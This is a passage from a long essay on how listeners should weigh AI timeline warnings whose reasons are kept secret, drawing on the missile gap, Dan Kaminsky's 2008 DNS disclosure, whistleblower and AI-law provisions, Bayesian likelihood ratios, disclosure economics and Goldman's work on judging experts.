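The real number was four, according to Fred Kaplan, a journalist and historian of nuclear strategy, who spoke on a panel published as JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*. The historian Dwayne Day gives the same figure in *Of myths and missiles*.

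The Air Force had an obvious interest in a high number. Kaplan explained that more Soviet missiles meant America needed more missiles and bombers, and so a bigger Air Force budget. The Air Force's estimates were the highest, and Timothy Naftali, another historian on the panel, said it leaked them to the press. When better evidence arrived in 1961, the Air Force still put the Soviet force at two to five times the joint estimate. It argued partly that the Soviets must have the missiles to back up their aggressive foreign policy. Naftali said Nikita Khrushchev was in fact bluffing because he knew he was behind.

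But motive does not explain most of the mistake. The CIA had no missiles to buy, yet in 1960 it was still too high by 146, about three quarters of the Air Force's error of 196. Even the Army and Navy predicted more than twelve times too many. Stoertz blamed the lack of evidence about Soviet production, the shock of the Sputnik satellite in 1957, and the assumption that the Soviets would build missiles as fast as they could. He was partly defending his own work, as was the CIA when its *What was the Missile Gap?* called the estimates "reasonable, although erroneous". However, the Army and Navy figures support him, because it is hard to see what either service would have gained by exaggerating.

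The Army and Navy's low estimates were the closest to the truth, but Kaplan said that officials did not take them very seriously because they assumed that the two services had interests of their own. The Army would get no money from a race in long-range missiles, and many in the Navy had turned against nuclear weapons after losing an earlier budget fight to the Air Force. Anyone who discounted forecasts because of the forecasters' motives would have discounted the best forecast available as well as the worst.

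Unlike a forecaster with a secret reason for alarm, President Eisenhower had a secret reason not to be alarmed. He correctly denied that there was a missile gap, but he could not give his evidence without revealing the U-2 spy planes, and critics said he must be either a knave or a fool. His evidence was also incomplete, because the planes could not photograph the whole Soviet Union. As Day describes, Air Force analysts insisted that large numbers of missiles could be hidden in the places nobody had seen. In 1961, satellite photographs left too few of those places for that to be plausible.

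Taylor's word "lie" is therefore too strong for the episode as a whole, though her milder claim about motivated reasoning fits the Air Force well. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's secretary of defence, gave a similar explanation in a conversation that the president secretly recorded. He thought the myth had come from "emotionally guided but nonetheless patriotic individuals" in the Pentagon. The United States still went on to build about 1,000 ICBMs after its leaders knew they were ahead, for reasons that Kaplan and Naftali both called political.

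### The dispute six years later

About six years after Taylor's essay appeared, Constantin returned to the discussion and wrote that she had been "way too bearish" about the practical and economic effects of AI. In her view, the boosters, whatever their incentives, had been directionally right in 2019 that people were drastically underrating AI and that it had plenty of room to grow. She still thought some of them had made bad arguments, and that "AGI" might have been the wrong word for what was coming. She also withdrew some of her praise for the public figures she had once described as only saying true things.

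This concession deserves some weight because it comes from someone who had shared much of Taylor's suspicion. The boosters had money at stake, and they were still right about the direction. In the missile gap debate, the people who stood to gain from an alarming forecast were wrong. A listener who knew only about the incentives could not have told the two cases apart.

But Constantin was conceding a point about AI's practical importance, and Taylor had never denied that deep learning might change the world within 20 years. The forecast in Taylor's anecdote doesn't expire until 2039, and the one she attributed to technology executives doesn't expire until 2029. Her dismissal of short timelines does look worse now, since much of the debate concerns dates between the late 2020s and the 2040s.

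None of this shows that the secret reasons were good. Most boosters argued in public, using public evidence. One reader complained in 2019 that Taylor had left out AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess and Go, and generative adversarial networks, which could produce realistic images. Someone who followed Christiano's rule and ignored secret reasons could have studied those results and concluded that AI was improving quickly.

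An organization with hidden reasons could also have been right about the direction by luck, or because it had read the same papers as everyone else. MIRI's closed research included a search for an alternative to gradient descent, but the progress that changed Constantin's mind came from systems trained with gradient descent. Whichever organization Taylor had in mind could now publish its 2019 reasoning, because after seven years of progress most of its technical secrets would probably be little use to a rival.

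## The case for disclosing the reasons in confidence

Taylor thought people with dangerous reasons had a third option besides publishing them or asking to be believed. It came up under her essay, in an exchange with Vaniver, the MIRI employee who had imagined techniques X and Y.

Vaniver described a researcher, Alice, who won't discuss biological catastrophes in public because terrorists might take up biological weapons. Someone who thinks her fears are overblown then writes that such weapons are very hard to use and that nobody should waste money on countermeasures. Alice could refute this by listing the steps, but the list would serve as instructions, so she says nothing.

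Under the third option, Alice explains her reasons to Carol, an arbiter the public trusts, and Carol announces how sound they are. The public never sees Alice's reasoning, but it gets the opinion of someone who has seen it and gains nothing if Alice turns out to be right.

Vaniver wondered whether any such arbiters existed. Many people who seem to have everyone's trust are trusted because of private impressions, such as when a friend says he has talked to Carol and she seems sensible. The public would then be using one unexplained judgement to support another. Taylor agreed that nobody has everyone's trust, but she thought two people who distrust each other can often find a third they both trust. A chain of such people could connect Alice to a listener who has never heard of her.

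Only Carol has to see the reasons, since the next person in the chain needs just her verdict and some grounds for trusting her. But each link adds a chance of error. If every link is 90% reliable and the errors are independent, a chain of three is about 73% reliable (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). That is worse than one arbiter everybody trusts, but it may be much better than Alice's word alone.

Carol's verdict can also do harm. If she confirms that the reassuring article is wrong, terrorists learn that biological weapons are easier to use than they had thought, and this is more useful to them the more widely she is trusted. Similarly, if she vouched for a pair of techniques like X and Y, AI companies might start looking for that pair. Carol can reduce the danger by saying only that Alice's forecast is well supported, but then listeners learn less.

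Computer security researchers had argued about a similar problem long before Taylor wrote. In 2008, one of them tried something close to Carol's role in practice.

### Dan Kaminsky's warning

In early 2008, the security researcher Dan Kaminsky found a flaw in the domain name system (DNS), which translates website names into numerical addresses. An attacker could use it to intercept email or send people to a fake copy of their bank's website. The flaw was in the system's design, so no single company could fix it. According to MIT Technology Review's *The Flaw at the Heart of the Internet* (2008), Kaminsky needed only 20 seconds to explain the flaw to Paul Vixie, who ran the nonprofit behind the most widely used DNS software. Vixie told him never to repeat it over an unsecured mobile phone.

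Sixteen people from Cisco, Microsoft and the main groups that wrote DNS software met at Microsoft's headquarters on 31 March. Some had flown in from Europe without knowing why, as Joshua Davis (2008) reported in *Secret Geek A-Team Hacks Back, Defends Worldwide Web*. Kaminsky showed them an attack that took over a server in less than 10 seconds. They agreed to prepare patches in secret and release them all on the same day. Attackers often study a patch to find the flaw it fixes, so the group chose a patch that would hide the flaw's exact nature.

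The patches came out on 8 July. Kaminsky announced that DNS had a serious flaw and urged everyone to install the patch at once. He withheld the details, promising to reveal them on 6 August at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas, and asked other researchers not to speculate in public for 30 days.

Many security researchers were unimpressed by Kaminsky's announcement of a DNS flaw. Thomas Ptacek, of the firm Matasano Security, wrote on Twitter that he doubted there was "any meat" to it, and argued that experts had known about the basic weakness since the 1990s (McMillan, 2008, *Hackers gang up on Kaminsky over DNS*). Another blogger suspected that someone had disclosed the same flaw three years earlier. Dino Dai Zovi, a researcher known for breaking into Apple computers, thought that so much publicity with so little detail suggested a vested interest. He and others noted that the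 timing suited Kaminsky's conference talk well.

System administrators had a more practical complaint. The patch did not work properly with some corporate firewalls, and they could not weigh that risk against a danger nobody would describe to them.

Two people who knew the details defended Kaminsky. Vixie said the flaw was different from the one disclosed three years earlier, but he had organized the response, so he was not a neutral witness. David Dagon, a DNS researcher at Georgia Tech, said it was not plausible that the world's DNS vendors had all released patches together for no reason. Dagon's argument was good, and anyone could check it without knowing the secret.

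On 9 July, Kaminsky explained the flaw to Ptacek, Dai Zovi and Rich Mogull, founder of the security firm Securosis, on a conference call. They promised to keep it secret until 6 August. Kaminsky also briefed a fourth person, whom Mogull (2008) declined to name in *More On The DNS Vulnerability*.

The three were convinced. Ptacek published a retraction the same day. Financial Cryptography's *DNS rebinding attack/patch* (2008) quoted it: "Dan Was Right. I Was Wrong." Mogull called the work one of the most exceptional research projects he had ever seen. He also admitted that he had helped with the original press conference before he knew the details, relying entirely on Kaminsky's reputation, and called this a bad habit.

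It took about a day to turn the loudest sceptic into a supporter without telling the public anything about how the attack worked. This is the best evidence for Taylor's proposal, but not everyone was satisfied. On 18 July, in a mailing-list thread called *Speculation*, Richard Bejtlich (2008) wrote that people who advised managers could not tell their executives to "trust Dan", because they needed to compare costs and benefits and to know how the fix worked. Three outsiders had vouched for Kaminsky by then, but their word that the flaw was serious did not provide that information.

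Ptacek had not become an ally either. In the same thread, he objected to Kaminsky's request that researchers who found the flaw independently keep quiet. He had also complained that a "cabal" of Vixie and Kaminsky was deciding who got to know. Vixie answered that discoverers had always chosen whom to tell, and would be less willing to share their findings if others took that choice away.

### How the secret got out

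On 21 July Halvar Flake, a German researcher, published a guess about the flaw after reading some basic material, including the German Wikipedia entry on DNS. He said his guess was probably wrong. Flake (2008), in *DNS Speculation*, agreed with nearly everything Kaminsky had done, including withholding the details, but did not think silence from everyone else would gain any time.

Later that day, a post on Matasano's blog confirmed that he was right and explained the flaw in detail. The firm had written it in advance to have it ready for Kaminsky's talk. CircleID's *DNS Security Flaw Secret Leaked Prior to Set Date* reports that Ptacek removed the post and apologized, saying it had been posted by mistake. By then other people had copied it. Within days, a security project published working attack code, and about a week after the leak someone took over an AT&T server in Texas and sent its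 users to a fake Google page full of advertisements.

The people who met at Microsoft had kept the secret for more than three months. It came out 12 days after the conference call, 16 days early. The difference may have more to do with the checkers' work than with their honesty. Software makers had good reason to keep quiet until their customers were safe, whereas Ptacek's firm had a blog and wanted to be ready to post. Vixie (2008), in *DNS issue accidentally leaked?*, was astonished that a finished description had been stored unencrypted on a networked computer.

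The secret could also have got out without the checkers, because other people were able to find the flaw on their own. *Black Ops 2008* (Kaminsky, 2008) reports that the first person to do so took about two days. Apparently that person and most of the others who found it kept quiet.

The damage from the leak could have been much worse. By 6 August, internet providers had protected more than 120 million broadband customers and 70% of Fortune 500 companies had patched their systems, though 30 to 40% of the internet's name servers were still vulnerable. Nobody can say how many of those patches were due to Ptacek's retraction, because the press had also covered the warning heavily. Vixie believed that expert opinion mattered a great deal, and complained that every time a blogger said the flaw was nothing new, more universities, companies and internet providers decided not to patch. If he was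 right, public doubt was putting people in danger, and reducing that doubt was worth some risk to the secret.

After his talk, Kaminsky received a mock award for the year's "most overhyped bug". Dai Zovi presented it, four weeks after the call had convinced him that the bug was real.

### Conditions for a confidential check

Kaminsky later decided that his critics had been right to doubt him. In *This Was Not What I Had In Mind*, Kaminsky (2008) wrote that it was too easy to make things up if you could tell critics that proof would be unsafe. He regretted refusing to tell anyone else in the security industry what the flaw was, and said he would never refuse again. He argued that researchers could not vouch for their own discoveries, and that without review by others they did not understand how serious those discoveries were.

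Kaminsky also worried about imitators. Other researchers had begun to announce flaws without details, and reporters assumed that each one might destroy the internet. A dishonest company could invent a flaw and sell protection against it, and the longer it delayed releasing the details, the more it would sell. Kaminsky proposed that a council of experts sign non-disclosure agreements and examine any flaw supposedly too dangerous to describe. He expected the council to reject almost all of these claims.

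Readers found many problems with the council. Its members would learn about valuable flaws early. Researchers who wanted publicity for a talk would have no reason to submit to it, especially after the leak. One false alarm would ruin its reputation, and anyone it turned away could set up a rival council. A scheme for AI forecasts would face most of these problems, and the events of 2008 suggest four things it would have to settle.

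Kaminsky picked the people who checked his claim. This would normally be a serious weakness, because a speaker can brief ten people and mention only the three who agreed. The call was convincing because Ptacek had already attacked the claim in public and had to admit he was wrong. Mogull's support was weaker evidence, since he had helped launch the announcement. Speakers could reasonably suggest checkers as long as a known critic can reject names or add one, but they should also publish the full list of people they have briefed. Even in this fairly successful case, the public never learned the fourth person's name or opinion.

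Kaminsky's checkers heard the whole attack and could tell whether it would work. A forecast is much harder to check. Carol might understand techniques X and Y perfectly and still not know whether the combination would lead to AGI, because nobody has built it. Her verdict would be an opinion about an argument, and another expert might disagree. She would be more reliable on narrower questions, such as whether an unpublished result exists, whether it shows what the speaker claims, and whether publishing it would help anyone build AGI. She would also need to see the evidence that points the other way, which a sincere but biased speaker may not think to include.

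**Whether the checker may publish a negative finding.** Nobody tested this in 2008, because everyone known to have been on the call was persuaded. Ptacek remained free to criticize Kaminsky's methods, which makes his praise for the discovery more believable. If an agreement lets Carol speak only if she finds the reasons convincing, the public cannot tell a negative review from no review. She should be able to say "I have seen the reasons and they are weak" without describing them. Kaminsky thought that avoiding the council would also be informative, and that critics could hold it against anyone who did.

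**When secrecy ends.** Ptacek and the others knew that an audience in Las Vegas would soon judge their judgement. The date had a purpose too, since administrators needed time to install the patch. There is no patch for an idea that speeds up AI, so a scheme for timelines would need some other limit, such as a review every year or the moment when somebody else publishes the idea. (A hash commitment, a short code computed from the hidden document, could later prove that the speaker had not changed it, but would not tell anyone how good it was.)

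Checkers also need a rule for what to do when an outsider guesses correctly. Matasano had planned to publish if anyone else made a "confirmed public disclosure", but Flake's guess was unconfirmed until Matasano's own post. Before then, it was one of several theories about the flaw, and Flake himself doubted it. Checkers should refuse to comment on any guess, including the wrong ones.

Kaminsky thought a partial disclosure made sense only if it asked people to do something, and this test also applies to warnings about AI. In July 2008, people could install a patch. Someone who says AGI is near but keeps the reasons secret often asks for nothing so definite. In that case, Carol's confirmation would make the warning more believable, but listeners might still not know how to act on it.

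### Channels for AI companies and their staff

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposed a version of this arrangement for AI companies. It called for developers to make verifiable claims about safety, security, fairness and privacy. One of its ideas was that outside auditors could have secure access to a company's private information and report whether its claims were accurate. The usual difficulty is that an auditor who depends on the company for pay has a reason to be lenient. The paper recommended that a task force study how to conduct and fund such audits. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has since reviewed confidential material from AI companies, and some companies have promised to let outside evaluators work inside them.

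An auditor can usually see only what the company agrees to show, and so may miss something that an employee knows about and the company would prefer to hide. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. According to AIWI, which supports AI whistleblowers, the group formed after Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticize the company. He risked losing nearly $2 million in equity.

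The letter asked AI companies to accept four principles:

1. They would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or punish critics by withholding money they had earned.
2. They would set up an anonymous way for current and former employees to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent organization with relevant expertise.
3. They would support a culture of open criticism, in which employees could also raise concerns with the public.
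4. They would not retaliate against employees who published confidential information about risks after other processes had failed.

The independent organization in the second principle could act as Carol, but the principle does not require it, the board or the regulators to tell the public what they conclude. The fourth principle partly makes up for this, because an employee whose concern is not addressed could publish it. The possibility of publication also gives the company a reason to take the confidential route seriously.

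William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee who signed the letter, argued that nobody should have to trust a company to deal with such concerns on its own. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, he distinguished trade secrets, which could help a competitor copy a system, from other confidential information such as internal discussions. This distinction is useful for timelines because an employee could reveal that colleagues privately expect AGI much sooner than their company admits, without explaining how any of its models work.

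As of late 2026, the letter still binds no company, but California law now requires some of what it asked for. The law was enacted on 29 September 2025 (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025) and took effect on 1 January 2026. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* explains that companies must create confidential channels for employees to report safety concerns, and that the law protects these employees from retaliation. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators removed contractors from this protection before the bill passed, which made it narrower than its supporters first wanted.

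The law also requires companies themselves to disclose some information in confidence. The California Legislature's *SB 53* requires the largest developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their most capable models. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another schedule in writing, according to PolicyRisk's *California SB 53*. The requirement covers models the public has never seen, and some of the private evidence for short timelines may come from such models.

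An earlier version of the bill would have made companies publish these assessments. The final version keeps the summaries confidential, and the California Legislature also exempted them from the state's public records act, so journalists cannot get them through records requests. From 2027 the office must publish an annual report on safety incidents, with anonymized and combined details, but it need not cover the summaries. State officials, who see only the summaries that companies write, may therefore learn that a company considers its unreleased models dangerous but have no regular way to tell anyone outside government.

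Other parts of the law may make it easier to find out later whether a company was honest. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details from the documents they publish, but they must explain the redactions and keep the full versions for five years. The law also forbids false or misleading statements about these risks, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. This exception would probably protect a company that sincerely exaggerated a risk, if its mistake was reasonable. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which legislators reduced from $10 million.

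The European Union's AI Act (2024) imposes similar duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable models. These companies must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. Those that follow the EU's voluntary code of practice also send the office a report on each such model, including its risk assessment. The Commission can demand further documents and evaluate models itself, so it can see much more than California's officials. But its staff must protect trade secrets and other confidential information, and anything the public learns about a risk assessment usually comes from the company's own summary.

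Neither law requires companies to say when they expect AGI. A company that expected it in 2028 would have to report the dangers it had identified, but it could keep the date and its reasons for it private. The European duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them with fines until 2 August 2026. Two months later, there is very little evidence of how much information it will demand or make public.

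## How far an unexplained warning should move a listener

Christiano advised listeners to give little weight to supposed secrets, but "little" could mean changing an estimate by one percentage point or by ten. A listener can work out the amount with Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a belief in light of new evidence. The listener estimates how likely this speaker would be to give this warning if it were true, and how likely if it were false. The first figure divided by the second is the likelihood ratio.

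The arithmetic is simplest with odds, the probability that something will happen divided by the probability that it won't:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that AGI will arrive within ten years. The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. His odds are 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25. A researcher then tells him that it will arrive within ten years but that she can't say why. If she is twice as likely to say this if the claim is true as if it is false, his odds double to 0.5, and his probability rises to 33%.

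Now suppose she works for a company seeking investors and would probably say the same thing in either case. If the ratio is only 1.1, his odds rise to 0.275 and his belief to about 22%.

The ratio depends on what other people in her position would say, because the listener can't tell whether she is careful. Suppose six out of ten such people are careful, and would give the warning 90% of the time if AGI were coming and 10% of the time if it weren't. The other four would give it either way. The listener would then hear the warning 94% of the time if AGI were coming and 46% of the time if it weren't, a ratio of about 2. If only one in ten were careful, the figures would be 99% and 91%, and the ratio would fall to about 1.1. A careful speaker in the second group would therefore barely change the listener's mind, through no fault of her own.

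The speaker's rate of false warnings also limits how far the listener should move. If she would give the warning 30% of the time even when she was wrong, the likelihood ratio cannot exceed 3.3 (1 ÷ 0.3), since she can't give it more than 100% of the time when she is right. A listener who starts at 20% should therefore end no higher than about 45%, even if her hidden reasons are excellent. For the warning to bring him to 90%, she would have to give it less than 3% of the time when she was wrong. A listener who started at 50% could go as high as 77% after the same warning, so two listeners can agree completely about the speaker and still end up with very different beliefs.

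An arbiter can raise the limit on how far a warning should move a listener, because her verdict depends on the reasons themselves. Suppose that, after a warning with a ratio of 2, Carol would endorse the reasons 60% of the time if AGI were coming and 20% of the time if it weren't. Her endorsement triples the odds, which brings the total ratio to 6 and the listener's belief to 60%. If she rejects the reasons, the odds halve and his belief returns to 20%, where it was before the warning.

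The same rule applies when a speaker could have given a warning and didn't. If she would warn 60% of the time when AGI was coming and 30% of the time when it wasn't, a listener who starts at 20% should move to 33% if she warns him and to about 13% if she doesn't. A person who becomes more worried after each warning, but never less worried when well-placed people give none, will end up too worried.

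### When silence is a bad sign

Economists have studied what a listener should infer when someone could show her evidence and chooses not to. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) imagined a salesman who knows several facts about a product. The salesman can show or hide each fact but cannot misstate it, perhaps because buyers can test the product or because the law forbids false advertising. Milgrom found that the buyer's best response is "extreme skepticism", or assuming that anything the salesman hides is very bad. The salesman then does best to show everything.

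Sanford Grossman published essentially the same argument at about that time. Jiang (2023), in *BA 932 Session 5 Verifiable Disclosure with Strategic Withholding*, explains it with a firm whose value lies between 0 and 1, and the same steps work for evidence about AI. Suppose the strength of each speaker's evidence lies between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and each speaker wants her evidence to seem as strong as possible. If nobody shows anything, listeners will assume a strength of 1/2. Everyone above 1/2 then gains by showing her evidence. Those still silent average 1/4, so everyone above 1/4 shows hers, and listeners lower their estimate of the rest to 1/8. This continues until practically everyone has shown her evidence.

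This result holds only if the speaker loses nothing by showing evidence and everyone knows she has some. Milgrom added that the listener must be able to detect when she is hiding something. If warnings about AI met these conditions, listeners could treat a refusal to explain as an admission that the reasons were worthless, and many sceptics seem to reason roughly this way. A person who openly says she is withholding her reasons meets Milgrom's condition, but she may well not meet the other two. Economists have worked out what happens in each case.

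### When showing the evidence has a cost

In 1983 Robert Verrecchia considered a manager who has to pay a cost, *c*, to disclose what he knows. Commercial secrets are the usual example, since rivals can use what a firm tells its investors. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, gives a simplified version in which the manager discloses only if his information is better than some threshold *T*. A manager exactly at the threshold must do equally well either way. If he discloses, investors value his information at *T*, but he pays *c*. If he stays silent, they give him the average of everyone who is silent. So

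*T* − *c* = average strength of the evidence below *T*.

If strength is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the average strength below *T* is *T*/2. The equation becomes *T* − *c* = *T*/2, so *T* = 2*c*.

With a disclosure cost of 0.2, speakers disclose only evidence stronger than 0.4. Listeners rate everyone who stays silent at 0.2, which is much too low for a speaker at 0.39 and much too high for one at 0.01, but listeners can't tell the two apart. If the cost is 0.5 or more, nobody discloses. Listeners then rate silence at 0.5, the average for all speakers, so silence is no longer a bad sign.

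A speaker who says that her reasons are an information hazard is in effect claiming a high *c*. The harm from disclosure may fall on others, but if she cares about the public, it will influence her decision as harm to herself would. Listeners who accept such claims can no longer treat silence as a sign of weak evidence. But a speaker with poor evidence can make the same claim just as easily, and will gain from being grouped with people whose evidence is better.

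Smith mentions a common criticism of Verrecchia's model, which is that the cost of disclosure is the same however good the information is. But the best reasons for a short timeline are often the most dangerous to publish. So although the silent speakers in the model always have the weakest evidence, some of those who stay silent about a real hazard may have the strongest.

Suppose that evidence stronger than 0.8 is too dangerous to show and that speakers can freely show anything weaker. Those with evidence between about 0.43 and 0.8 will explain themselves. Everyone else will stay silent, and listeners will rate them all at the group's average, about 0.43. Nearly a third of the silent speakers have evidence above 0.8, and this rating is about half what they deserve. The rest average about 0.22, so listeners rate them about twice as high as they should. A reader who studied every published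 argument would see only middling evidence and could easily conclude that nothing stronger existed.

This also affects how listeners should treat a partial explanation. In another version of Milgrom's model, the buyer has time for only a few facts. The salesman shows the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those he has seen. That assumption is sensible for an advertisement, but a researcher who withholds some of her reasons because they are dangerous to share may be withholding her best ones.

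The excuse for withholding reasons should weaken with time. Zhu, in *Verrecchia (1983)*, points out that the cost of disclosure could fall as information ages, which would lower the threshold for disclosing. If the cost drops from 0.3 to 0.1, the threshold drops from 0.6 to 0.2, and speakers with evidence between those two values will now disclose. Someone who still won't explain a warning years later, when the techniques she had in mind are probably common knowledge, deserves less credit than she did at first.

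### Does she have any reasons at all?

Commercial harm cannot explain every case in which people withhold information. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, studied managers who withhold information that would change their firm's share price but not its future earnings. He argued that they can do this because investors don't know whether a manager has learned anything. A manager who knows nothing cannot prove it, so a manager with bad news can pretend to know nothing.

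If there is a 50% chance that a speaker has no evidence, Jiang's version of the formula gives a threshold of about 0.41 on the same scale from 0 to 1, and listeners also rate silence at 0.41. If the chance is only 10%, both fall to about 0.24. The surer listeners are that a speaker has evidence, the lower they rate her silence. The head of an AI company has certainly seen unpublished results, whereas a blogger may not have. If neither mentions any, listeners should count the silence more heavily against the company head, unless he has a good reason to keep the results private.

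A person who gives an unexplained warning has the opposite problem to Dye's managers, because she claims to know something and cannot prove it. Some listeners will doubt that her evidence exists, and others will believe it exists but doubt its quality.

These models help show how the pressures work, but they predict people's behavior poorly. Smith notes that managers disclose bad news more often than the models can explain. The models assume that managers care only about their firm's short-term share price, while real managers also worry about lawsuits and may want a reputation for being frank. Similarly, many AI researchers would not invent a hazard to protect a weak argument even if they could get away with it, but listeners need some evidence about which researchers those are.

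### Judging the speaker

A listener who cannot judge the reasons for a warning may still be able to judge the person giving it. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice should choose between two experts who disagree. Some philosophers, including Tyler Burge and Richard Foley, hold that a bare assertion gives even a hearer who knows nothing about the speaker some reason to believe it. Goldman did not try to settle this, but he pointed out that what the hearer learns about the speaker can easily matter more. Suppose you are in a parked car with your eyes closed, and someone nearby is describing the cars that pass. You would normally believe him, but if you open your eyes and see that he is wearing a blindfold, you no longer have any reason to.

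Goldman also noted that default trust is no help when experts contradict each other, because nobody can believe both. He listed five kinds of evidence that a novice might use instead:

1. The arguments that the experts give for their own views and against their rivals'.
2. Agreement from other experts.
3. Appraisals of the experts by people qualified to judge them, including formal credentials.
4. Evidence about the experts' interests and biases.
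5. Their track records.

An unexplained warning takes away the first, which is useful even though a novice usually can't tell whether a technical argument is sound. Goldman observed that he can still watch how the argument does in a debate. If one expert answers every objection and her opponent never manages to, she probably knows more about the subject. This evidence is imperfect, because a skilled debater can seem better informed than she is. But if the argument is secret, even the experts on the other side can't try to refute it, so the novice learns nothing from their failure to do so.

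Carol would come under the third heading. Credentials show that a speaker is generally competent, but an arbiter who has seen the speaker's reasons can judge whether they were competent this time.

On interests and biases, Goldman cited a 1999 study in which Mark Friedberg and colleagues examined published reports on new cancer drugs. Unfavourable conclusions appeared in 38% of the reports funded by nonprofit organizations and 5% of those funded by drug companies. This doesn't prove that the companies influenced the results, since they may have mainly funded studies of drugs that already looked promising. But if 38% of the drugs in the company-funded studies also deserved an unfavourable conclusion, at least 33 of every 38 disappointing drugs, or about 87%, didn't get one. In that case, a reader of a company-funded report that wasn't unfavourable should have used a likelihood ratio of at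 most 1.15, close to the 1.1 in the example of the researcher whose company wants investors.

An unfavourable report from a drug company would have been much more informative than a favourable one, because companies so rarely funded unfavourable ones. By the same reasoning, a warning about AI deserves more weight when the speaker is likely, on balance, to lose money or a job by giving it.

Some philosophers think Goldman was too hopeful. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* agrees with him that novices have little chance of settling the technical question themselves, but questions whether assessing the experts will reliably give them a better-justified view. Even so, a listener has to decide how to respond to an unexplained warning, and ignoring it completely is also a judgement about the speaker.

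### Several warnings from one source

Agreement among experts is especially hard to interpret when their reasons are hidden, because the listener can't tell from the warnings alone whether the experts reached their conclusions independently. Suppose five researchers at an AI company each give him an unexplained warning, and each warning would have a ratio of 2 on its own. If the five had reached their conclusions independently, the combined ratio would be 32 (2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2), and his belief would rise from 20% to 89%. But if the first had seen an impressive result and the other four had simply believed her, the ratio would still be 2, and his belief should rise only to 33%.

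Goldman compared this to a rumour, which does not become more credible when a second and third person repeat it. He also gave a proof. To combine two warnings, a listener multiplies the ratio for the first by a ratio for the second, and the second ratio has to take account of the fact that the first person has already spoken:

P(second warns, given that the first has and the claim is true) ÷ P(second warns, given that the first has and the claim is false)

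If the second person always repeats what the first says, both probabilities are 100% and the ratio is 1. The ratio is also 1 if she agrees only 80% of the time, or 40%, as long as she is equally likely to agree whether the first person is right or wrong. Whenever the ratio is 1, her agreement is worthless as evidence. Goldman called such a person a "non-discriminating reflector".

A second opinion adds evidence if the person giving it might have caught a mistake. Goldman described two ways this can happen. The second person may have her own evidence, such as a separate experiment, or she may have listened to her colleague's reasons, thought of objections the colleague had missed, and found answers to them. If she would then agree 80% of the time when the claim was true and 60% of the time when it was false, her agreement would have a likelihood ratio of 1.33. Combined with the first warning,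 it would raise the listener's belief in the claim to 40%.

The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that people could treat experts as independent unless they had a reason not to. Goldman disagreed, because people in the same field are very often influenced by the same third person, even if they have never influenced each other. His objection seems right for AI timelines, where many people who give warnings work together or read the same forums. A small group whose members checked the evidence separately may deserve more weight than a much larger group that shares one source.

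When five forecasters publish their reasons, readers can see whether they all cite the same result. If the reasons are secret, the forecasters have to disclose the overlap themselves. A researcher could say that she is relying on the same experiment as a colleague, and whether she has seen the data or only heard about it. This would reveal that the experiment exists, which might occasionally be sensitive, but it would usually help a rival very little. Without such disclosure, a cautious listener should count several warnings from one organization as little more than one.

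A listener can also double count evidence he already has. If half of a speaker's case rests on published results that helped bring the listener to 20%, only the private half should move him further.

### Bets, near-term predictions and track records

A speaker who can't give her reasons can still do something that would be unwise if she were wrong, such as placing a large bet. Suppose that when the warning is false, she would give it 30% of the time but give it with a large bet only 10% of the time. If she would give it with a bet 60% of the time when it is true, the ratio for a warning with a bet is 6, the same as for the arbiter's confirmation in the earlier example.

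Bets work better against lying than against motivated reasoning. A speaker who has fooled herself will be happy to bet, although the prospect of losing money may make her think again. The stake also has to be large compared with what she gains from being believed. A company founder who hopes to raise billions of dollars could accept losing $10,000 in exchange for the publicity.

If she expects a catastrophe, she also could not collect her winnings after it happened. The doubter can solve this by paying first. Suppose he gives her $100 today, and she promises to pay him $200 in ten years if the catastrophe has not happened. Ignoring interest, she should accept if she thinks the chance of catastrophe is above 50%. But money that earns 7% a year also nearly doubles in ten years. If she would otherwise have to borrow at a higher rate, the offer is a cheap loan, and we could not infer what she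 expects from her accepting it.

Near-term predictions, which Yudkowsky expected from anyone with real secret knowledge about timing, can be settled sooner. To be useful, they have to be about something that other people doubt. Suppose an event has a 90% chance of happening if a forecaster's undisclosed reasons are good, while everyone else gives it 30%. If the event happens, the likelihood ratio in favour of her reasons is 3 to 1. If it doesn't, the ratio is 1 to 7 (10% ÷ 70%). A listener who initially gave her reasons a 20% chance of being good would raise that to 43% in the first case and lower it to about 3% in the second. If everyone else had given the event 85%, her success would barely have moved him.

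A bold prediction, like an outline of an argument, can give a rival a hint. It may also be weak evidence about the longer term, because two researchers can agree about next year's systems and disagree about whether any system of that kind will ever become AGI. A speaker who makes many predictions can later mention only the ones that came true, so she should publish the whole list in advance.

Goldman thought that track records might be the best evidence available to a novice. His example was the claim that there will be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. In 2000 only an expert could have known whether this was true, but on that day anyone in Santa Fe will be able to look up and see. If a person repeatedly makes such claims and turns out to be right, novices can conclude that she has some special knowledge, even if they never find out what it is. A listener can therefore use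 a track record to assess someone whose reasons are secret.

A common way to score probability forecasts is to square the gap between the probability and the outcome, with lower scores being better. A forecaster who says 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. If she says 80% on ten questions and eight of the events happen, her average is 0.16, which is better than the 0.25 she would get by always saying 50%. But a person who answered ten yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin would get at least eight right about 5% of the time. Among a hundred guessers, probably five or six would do that well, and people would hear about those guessers and not the rest.

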